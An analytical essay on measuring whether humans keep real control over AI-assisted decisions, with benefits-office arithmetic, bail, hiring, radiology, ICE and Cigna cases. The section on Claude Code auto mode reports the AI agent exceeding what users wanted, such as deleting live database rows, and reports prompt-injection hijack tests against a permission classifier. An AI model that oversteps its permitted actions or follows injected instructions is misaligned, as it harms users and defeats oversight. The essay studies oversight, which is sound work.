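# Detecting the loss of human control in AI-assisted institutions before results get worse

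## How human control can fade while the figures look good

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, benefits agencies, police forces and software companies assign people to do this, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

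An institution can lose human control slowly, and its ordinary performance figures may not show it. Results depend on how often the machine is wrong and how well people catch its errors. If the machine improves faster than people get worse at catching errors, results get better. The practical problem is to find measures that reveal the decline while there is still time to act on it.

### A benefits office over three years

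In a hypothetical office that decides claims for a state benefit, an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations a month, each to pay or refuse a claim, and a human reviewer makes the final decision on each. An override is when a reviewer rejects or alters a recommendation, and it is a false override if the recommendation was right. The override rate is the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject or alter, rightly or wrongly. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they catch. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision and that a false override always produces a wrong one.

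In year one, the AI is wrong 400 times a month and right 9,600 times. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong recommendations (240) and miss the other 160. They also reject 1% of the right ones (96). They therefore override 336 recommendations a month, or 3.4% of the total. The office makes 256 wrong decisions, from the 160 missed errors and the 96 false overrides, for a final error rate of 2.6%.

By year two the supplier has improved the AI, which is now wrong only 100 times a month. The reviewers rarely see an error and have relaxed. They catch 20 of the 100 errors, miss 80, and reject about 20 (0.2%) of the 9,900 correct recommendations. Every figure on the manager's dashboard has improved. Overrides have fallen to 20 + 20 = 40, or 0.4%, and final errors to 80 + 20 = 100, or 1.0%.

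Suppose the legislature then changes the benefit rules, and the AI's errors return to 400 a month. The reviewers work as they did in year two. They catch 20% of the 400 errors (80) and miss 320. They also reject 0.2% of the 9,600 right recommendations, about 19. The final errors are 320 + 19 = 339, or 3.4%. The office made 256 errors a month in year one, when the AI was equally faulty. About 83 more claimants a month therefore get a wrong decision, and the whole difference comes from the reviewers.

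| Per month | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Caught by reviewers | 240 (60%) | 20 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| Missed | 160 | 80 | 320 |
| False overrides | 96 | 20 | 19 |
| All overrides | 336 (3.4%) | 40 (0.4%) | 99 (1.0%) |
| Final errors | 256 (2.6%) | 100 (1.0%) | 339 (3.4%) |
| Final errors with no reviewers at all | 400 (4.0%) | 100 (1.0%) | 400 (4.0%) |

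The office had its best results in year two, but the reviewers it was paying for did not improve them. They removed 20 errors and added 20 of their own, so the total number of errors would have been the same without them.

A little algebra shows why the usual figures cannot expose this. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of right recommendations that reviewers reject. Then:

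- override rate = wd + (1 − w)f
- final error rate = w(1 − d) + (1 − w)f

An office that knows only the two rates on the left has two equations and three unknowns, so it cannot work out d. It also needs an estimate of w, which it could get by asking specialists to decide a sample of cases afresh without seeing the AI's answer. The detection rate is then d = (override rate − final error rate + w) / (2w). With the numbers above, this recovers the 60% for year one and 20% for year two.

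The reviewers arguably did nothing wrong in year two. Had they kept their old habits with the better AI, they would have missed 40 errors and made 99 false overrides, and the office would have issued 139 wrong decisions instead of 100. Strict checking of a system that is nearly always right can do more harm than it prevents. On these numbers, the lighter habits give better results until the AI makes about 196 errors a month, above which the stricter habits do better. This comparison counts every error as equally serious, although wrongly refusing a claim may be worse than other errors. The lighter habits become a problem if the AI gets worse and the reviewers do not return to stricter checking, perhaps because they no longer can.

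OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, uses the term "lagging indicators" for injury and illness rates, which count events that have already happened. The final error rate is also a lagging indicator. A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs. OSHA's *Leading Indicators*, a guide for employers, describes such measures as tracking the events that lead up to injuries. In the benefits office, the detection rate is a leading indicator, since it fell from 60% to 20% well before final errors rose. The distinction matters most where the harm is rare and large, as in industrial plants with good injury records up to the day of a major accident.

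The override rate is harder to classify. It also fell, but some decline was expected because reviewers have less to override when the AI improves. If reviewers' habits had not changed, the rate would have fallen from 3.4% to 1.6%. It fell to 0.4% instead, and only someone who knew the AI's error rate could have told that this drop was too large.

### Authority on paper and in practice

The reviewers had the same right to reject a recommendation in all three years. This was their formal authority, the right to make or block a decision as written in rules and job descriptions. But their effective authority, the ability to change a decision in practice, shrank. Effective authority requires information, skill, time and freedom from penalty.

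The distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions, comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can hold the first while another holds the second. A superior can spend effort to find out which project is best. With probability E she succeeds, chooses that project and gains B. Otherwise she approves whatever her subordinate proposes, which on average brings her only a fraction q of B. Her expected gain, not counting her effort, is EB + (1 − E)qB. Being informed therefore gains her an extra (1 − q)B, which shrinks as the subordinate's proposals improve.

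Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, but their reasoning depends on what the superior knows, so it also applies when the subordinate is an AI system. If the system's recommendations are right 96% of the time, an informed review is worth 4% of B. At 99%, it is worth only 1% of B. A reviewer who weighs effort against gain will therefore review less often, and control can pass to the system without any change to job descriptions. The model also explains why an overloaded superior loses control, because she has no time to inform herself and so approves many proposals she would otherwise have rejected.

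Psychologists distinguish automation complacency, which is checking an automated system less because it usually works, from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over other evidence. In the benefits office, a complacent reviewer does not open the claimant's file, while a biased one finds a payslip in it that contradicts the AI and sides with the AI anyway. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found both failures in experts as well as novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias with current AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

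Reviewers can also lose effective authority while paying full attention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes a Polish case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, the Polish employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Client advisors had the power to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under these conditions, closer attention from the advisors would have changed little.

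An override concerns one recommendation, while a veto is a person's refusal to let a whole project, release or system go ahead or continue. An institution can keep one of these powers working and lose the other. The AI Act treats comparable powers separately. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular situation, and also that they be able to halt the system. In the benefits office, reviewers can override recommendations, but the power to veto presumably belongs to a senior official, who would have to suspend the AI when its errors returned and explain the backlog that followed.

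### What a typical dashboard records

The *Audit report of the 2024–25 annual performance statements* (2025) covers the eight headline measures of Services Australia, the agency that pays Australia's pensions and other social security. They include customer satisfaction (77.9 out of 100, below target), the administrative correctness of payments (98.1%, just above target) and work processed on time (92.4%, up from 71.8% a year earlier). The others cover trust, waiting times, the availability and use of digital channels, and cost. The auditor found that the statements presented the agency's performance fairly. The agency attributes part of its smaller backlog to a larger volume of automated health claims, yet none of the eight measures concerns whether staff understand, correct or could stop an automated system. Nothing in the statements suggests that staff have lost control, but these figures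 cannot show whether they have.

Four kinds of figure recur on dashboards of this sort. Accuracy is the most prominent, but it doesn't show whether people or the machine produced it. In year two of the example, it came entirely from the machine. Measuring accuracy also requires someone to judge which decisions were right, and that person's judgement may share the machine's blind spots. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. Auditors who check accuracy this way will tend to confirm errors they should find. A high accuracy score also doesn't mean that the underlying systems work properly. The Australian news outlet Region (2026) reported that an audit of the age pension, which Services Australia administers, found that the supervising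 department had been slow to make sure the IT systems supporting claims assessment worked as intended.

Throughput, the number of cases an office completes in a given time, doesn't measure whether reviewers had time to examine them. Faster approval may mean that the AI now lays out the evidence clearly, or that reviewers have stopped reading it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, is a severe example of the second. It compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, their performance targets prioritised volume over accuracy, and many staff processed notices without proper review. This would have looked like productivity on a throughput chart. Gaube and colleagues say more generally that productivity targets can reward people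 for accepting AI output quickly.

Review completion, the share of cases that a human has signed off, stood at 100% in the benefits office in all three years. It does not measure what the reviewer did before signing. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, contrasts ceremonial sign-off with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It warns that substantive review decays into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much work or the output reads fluently enough. Adding the rate of agreement still does not show which kind of review took place. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, and the EDPS accepts that this could reflect trust in the tool as well as a lack of independent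 judgement. Reviewers in the benefits office agreed with the AI 96.6% of the time in year one, when they were still catching most of its errors.

Complaints leave out everyone who stays silent, though they look like the most independent of the four indicators because they come from outside the office. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that people may not know how to object, or may fear that objecting will count against them. It recommends testing whether the procedure is accessible and whether a different person really re-examines the case. A claimant whom the office has wrongly paid has little reason to complain. Complaints are also a lagging indicator, because they arrive only after the wrong decision has reached the claimant.

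The EDPS has called for standard measures of how well human overseers perform, but there are at least five views on what those should measure. Some people would judge oversight by results, provided that the institution measures them properly. Others would count overrides and vetoes, test reviewers by planting known errors among real cases, examine whether the responsible people understand the work, or track who actually holds the power to decide. They disagree on four questions: whether results worsen early enough to give warning, whether reliable automation weakens the people who supervise it, whether any measure of oversight stays useful once it becomes a target, and whether it matters who decides when the results are good.

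## The view that results are the right test

Institutions employ reviewers to get better decisions. On this view, an institution should judge its people and AI together by the decisions they make, and should welcome fewer interventions as long as those decisions do not get worse. A supporter would therefore call year two in the benefits office a success, because errors and overrides both fell, and might add that the office no longer needed its reviewers.

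Whether that is sensible depends on how well people review. Their attention is limited, and confirming sound recommendations leaves less of it for difficult cases. Economists have used court and company records to examine what happened when people overruled an algorithm. In several large studies, the average override made results worse.

### Judges and hiring managers who overruled an algorithm

In many US courts, a bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial, with advice from an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain,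 which came to 18% of all recommendations. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so the researchers could assess their decisions against a single goal.

Raw misconduct rates would be a poor way to compare judges with the algorithm, because a judge who detains almost everyone will see little misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct that would follow from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order will match the benchmark, so any gap comes from ranking them differently.

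The harder problem is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court's near-random assignment of cases, which gave strict and lenient judges similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers could use those defendants' behavior to estimate how everyone below that score would have behaved if released.

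They found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the mean rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They apparently made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

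Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern among managers recruiting for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Fifteen firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. With the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, a useful gain in jobs where the median worker stayed 99 days. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whom they liked. The study covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires after testing began. It counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, and adjusted for the mix of applicants. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time.

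This comparison between managers was not an experiment, so some managers may have made exceptions because their green applicants were unusually weak. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over in favour of a red one and then hired in a later month. The greens among them stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. The firms that recorded output per hour did not seem to gain productivity from exceptions either. However, the data did not include job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the green applicants may have turned down an offer. A manager's impressions may also be more useful in skilled work.

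Part of the trouble seems to be that people decide inconsistently. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. A statistical model trained to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model copies what judges usually do and drops the variation from case to case, so its advantage suggests that much of this variation is noise. People may also intervene at the wrong moments. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

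### Overrides that improved results

Judging by results can favour human decisions over a machine's. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where managers can override prices set by an algorithm. In the first, with 32,000 products, the researchers randomly blocked some of the overrides that were forecast to do badly, which raised profits. In the second, with 650,000 products, they blocked overrides regardless of quality. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. The overrides forecast to do well had been making money, probably because the managers knew about fashion trends that were not yet in the algorithm's data.

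*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* describes a similar case at a car-parts retailer, where merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products in their growth stage. People may have an advantage where the sales history is still short. How an institution asks people to review an AI's recommendations may matter too. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers in a field experiment made fairer and more accurate decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the recommendations.

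In the best-designed bail study, the judge made better decisions than the algorithm would have. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Always following it would have made them worse, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

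This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, but the two studies evaluated different algorithms in different ways. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as given, including how harsh they were. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend detaining too many of them. Anyone who wants to judge by results therefore has to decide how bad it is to detain a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one, and they can't determine that from court data.

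Combining people with AI can also waste the strengths of both. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. For a supporter of the results view, this is a reason to remove people from some decisions entirely and leave them in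 full charge of others.

### Anthropic's case for automatic permission checks

Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses an AI model to write software and run commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace that default with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether a command may run. The change started with individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

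Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed action, but not Claude's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip the check. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to take over.

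Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to disagree with it on larger questions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic ran a trial to find out whether users were checking the commands they approved.

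A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not fall.

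| Dangerous commands in the trial | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction. The testers would have added little to the classifier. If either the testers or the classifier could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have been most useful.

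The trial is weaker evidence of how a careful engineer would perform. The testers had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it measures detection but not false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's evidence on false alarms is from March, when the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. In the same tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

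Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

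These figures are weaker evidence than the trial. Anthropic does not report assigning users to the two modes at random, so the people and tasks may have differed. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions. The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Comparing the risk in ordinary use would require knowing how often the system flags each kind of session.

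Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Claude Code, which is worth more to customers if it can work for hours without interruption. The company says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Outside firms ran some of the safety tests. In one, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But such attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the permission checks off, so the result is mostly due to the underlying models rather than the classifier.

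Even so, the size of the gap in the trial is hard to explain away. If ordinary users catch anything like 14% of dangerous commands, asking them to approve every command makes them responsible without protecting them much. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for such work and verifies each step by hand.

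### When results are a sufficient test

The results view works only if an institution can measure its results, learns them quickly and can expect future conditions to resemble those under which it measured them. Bail decisions meet the first condition better than most, because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied gave judges a narrow goal. In sentencing, judges also weigh punishment and deterrence, so, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a prediction of reoffending covers only part of the decision. Arrest records are an imperfect measure even of reoffending, since many crimes go unreported.

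Medicine has a related difficulty. Most of the chest conditions in the radiology experiment have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each reading with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. An institution that measures its results this way needs experts who can still judge cases well without the AI, and if it lets all its human skill decline, it can no longer trust its accuracy figures.

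Some results take much longer to appear than others. The firms in the hiring study could learn within a few months whether a recruit had stayed. If the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may take much longer to win an appeal, and a company may never discover that an AI agent has leaked its data. In such cases, results may look good just because the bad ones have not appeared yet.

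The last condition failed in the benefits office, where the rules changed in year three. In March 2020, the city in the bail study temporarily stopped using the algorithm because the pandemic had ended in-person interviews with defendants. Earlier results could not have shown how well judges would decide without it, since every judge in the data had seen the algorithm's scores. The results view also depends on people caring about the quality of a decision and not about who made it, which many would dispute.

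### What supporters would put on a dashboard

A dashboard based on this view would start with final errors, weighted by how much harm each kind does. It would break them down by type of case, because a good average can hide a group of cases in which people do better than the machine, as with the growth-stage products at the car-parts retailer. It would also show how many staff hours review takes and how much delay it causes. For software agents, the equivalent figures would be serious harms per thousand sessions, counting all sessions and not only flagged ones, and the share of harmless actions that the system blocks.

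The dashboard would also compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows this even where the law requires a human decision. The institution withholds the AI's recommendation in a random selection of cases. The difference in errors between these cases and the rest shows what the recommendation adds, and the same data give a range for how well the AI would have done alone. Where the law allows it, managers could instead block a random share of overrides, as Zalando did. Both methods work better for evaluating a system than for evaluating a person. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, but its estimates were still too imprecise to rate any particular judge reliably.

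The benefits office could use a simpler check, because specialists can work out afterwards what the right decision was. They would decide afresh only the claims on which a reviewer had overridden the AI, and the manager would subtract the false overrides from the correct ones. The difference is the net number of errors the reviewers removed, which was 240 − 96 = 144 a month in year one and 20 − 20 = 0 in year two. By having 40 claims a month re-examined, the manager would have learned in year two that review was not reducing errors overall. In year three, however, the figure rose to 80 − 19 = 61, although the reviewers were no more alert. They removed more errors only because the AI made more, and the calculation leaves out the 320 they missed.

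## The view that overrides and vetoes should be counted

A reviewer who never rejects a recommendation may have lost the ability to do so, however good the decisions are. Some people therefore want institutions to measure human authority by its use. They would log every override, veto and escalation to someone senior, along with the time each review takes. Such a log would cost little, because most case-handling software already records who clicked what and when. It also doesn't require anyone to know which decisions were correct. The benefits office would have had to pay specialists to find out how many of its decisions were wrong, but it could have counted overrides every evening for almost nothing.

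Gaube and colleagues describe a wider range of interventions: people can correct an output, halt a process, flag a case, escalate a decision, or have the system retrained or redesigned. For example, a radiologist might correct one report, while a developer who sees the same error in many reports might retrain the model. If the retraining works, radiologists will have fewer reports to correct. A log that covers only the radiologists would then record a drop in human intervention just after the most effective intervention.

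### What European rules ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to reverse its outputs or stop it. They must also be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

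The article requires overseers to have these powers, but it sets no expected rate of overrides and does not require institutions to show that anyone uses the powers. Critics such as the public policy researcher Ben Green argue that people often cannot perform the oversight that such rules assign to them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, public benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

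The 2025 EDPS paper says more about what makes oversight work, though it offers no legal interpretation. It takes four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues: overseers need a means of intervening, the information to evaluate a decision, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit the role. According to the paper, overseers can use their power to override only if they do not fear consequences from their employer for doing so. They may hold back because the system could later turn out to have been right.

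An override shows that somebody had the means to overrule the system and dared to use them. A lack of overrides doesn't show which of the four conditions failed, or whether any did. The EDPS therefore wants outside auditors to examine how far operators depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether they should record their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the institution to presume that the system is in effect deciding alone.

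### Three offices with the same override rate

The override rate is the sum of the AI errors reviewers catch (AI error rate × detection rate) and the correct recommendations they reject (share of correct recommendations × false override rate). The same override rate can therefore arise in very different ways.

Suppose three benefits offices each receive 10,000 recommendations a month and override about 1% of them. The first has a good AI and careful reviewers. The second is the office from year three of the earlier example, with a faulty AI and inattentive reviewers. The third has the same faulty AI, but its reviewers are as attentive as those in year one. They notice 240 of the 400 errors and wrongly suspect 96 sound recommendations, but they act on only 30% of their suspicions because their manager marks down anyone who disagrees with the system.

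| Per month | Good AI, careful reviewers | Faulty AI, inattentive reviewers | Faulty AI, penalised reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Errors that reviewers notice | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| Errors that they override | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| False overrides | 20 | 19 | 29 |
| All overrides | 100 (1.0%) | 99 (1.0%) | 101 (1.0%) |
| Final errors | 40 | 339 | 357 |

The third office has the worst results, although its reviewers are the most able of those checking a faulty system. The office could estimate its detection rate by having specialists decide a sample of cases afresh, but the estimate would be 18%, too close to the second office's 20% to tell the two apart. The offices need different remedies, because training would do little for the third office's reviewers, who already see the errors but are afraid to act on them.

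Asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's would distinguish the two. In the second office, those decisions would differ from the AI's about as often as reviewers override it. In the third, they would differ 336 times a month, while reviewers override the AI 101 times. This works only if managers cannot hold the recorded decisions against anyone.

Overrides can also be frequent without being selective. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations from an AI system built to reduce bias than unfair ones from a system that was not. They tended to put their company's interests first. An employer could not have identified the fairer system by counting their overrides.

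### Polish advisors who worked around the algorithm

The Polish employment service's algorithm scored the answers jobseekers gave in an interview at a computer. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, and the final calculation determined the person's category. According to a study published by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 preset answers. The study also reports that 2% of unemployed people fell into the first category, 65% into the second and 33% into the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

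Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study how the advisors supervised this system. Many advisors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, partly because of national policy and partly because of how each job centre was run. Advisors also worked around the system without openly correcting it.

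An override count misses such workarounds. If an advisor chose among the 22 answers to get a particular outcome, the database would show only that the advisor accepted the algorithm's category. The count would correctly show that advisors avoided open disagreement, but it would understate how much they influenced the result. That influence is hardly reliable oversight, since nobody can review corrections that advisors don't disclose.

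There was no outside figure to compare with the overrides either. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that Polish jobseekers could not question or appeal their category, and that those who refused profiling lost their unemployed status. A low number of complaints would therefore have meant very little.

### Overrides in US immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain or release many of the people it is trying to deport. In 2012 it adopted a tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, that scores how likely a person is to abscond or endanger the public and recommends what to do. Koulish and Evans (2022) describe the tool in *Punishing with Impunity* as an attempt to curb detention. Officers could disagree with the tool, and supervisors made the final decision.

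DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of ICE's parent department, counted 49,861 overrides in 228,095 cases (21.9%) between July 2012 and December 2013. But in 41,971 of those cases, the tool made no recommendation to override and left the decision to a supervisor. Excluding those cases, the override rate was 26.8%.

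ICE then changed the tool's scoring, and from January to August 2014 the override rate was 7.6%. The rate fell because ICE had moved the recommendations closer to what its officers were already deciding, whereas the similar fall in the benefits office had a different cause. The inspector general objected that ICE was measuring whether the tool matched decisions officers would have made anyway. ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release, so the lower override rate was no evidence that the recommendations had become more accurate. ICE answered that it wanted consistency with its own policies, that the tool was never meant to predict immigration judges' decisions, and that some overrides were desirable.

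For *The Human Factor* (2019), Koulish and Calvo obtained records of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, during which ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They argue that officials kept editing it so that staff would disagree with it less. But the disagreement rate also changed while the tool stayed the same. It fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, and rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. The fall may have happened because officers got used to the tool. Koulish and Calvo find the later rise harder to explain by familiarity and link it to politics, since the officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump.

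Officers disagreed with the tool more often when it rated someone low-risk than when it rated someone high-risk. They were mostly pushing towards detention, although the tool's sponsors had hoped it would soften their decisions. The total number of overrides doesn't show this, so a reader who took overrides as a sign of healthy human judgement would have missed it.

The Intercept (2020) reports that ICE removed bond from the tool's possible recommendations in 2015 and release in 2017. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the 2017 change to measure its effect. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, but officers still followed detention recommendations almost as often as before, so a count of overrides would have barely changed. When officers did order a release against the tool's advice, supervisors became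 more likely to overrule them.

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or 3.5%. These figures come from a later inspector general's report, which HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises. They cover only overrides from detention to release, so they cannot be compared with the 21.9% of ten years earlier. In a sample of 266 such releases, 190 records (71%) lacked a sufficient explanation. ICE required written reasons so that someone could check the overrides, but in most of the sampled cases no one could tell from the log whether the officer had been right.

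### Claims reviews that took 1.2 seconds

Institutions can measure how long reviewers spend on each decision, as well as how often they override the system. In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, used a system called PXDX, which applied fixed rules and was much simpler than current AI. It compared each claim with a list of approved tests for each diagnosis, and doctors employed by Cigna then signed the resulting denials in batches. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that worked with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

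At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, about 40 hours' work at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds. The review completion rate would have been 100%, and only the timing shows that nobody could have read the files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but would not explain further.

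A short review time can rule out a careful review, but a long one can't confirm it, because a file may sit open while the reviewer does something else. The 1.2 seconds also don't measure how many denials were wrong. A mismatch between a diagnosis and a test may be obvious, and the former executive who developed PXDX says it identified claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse.

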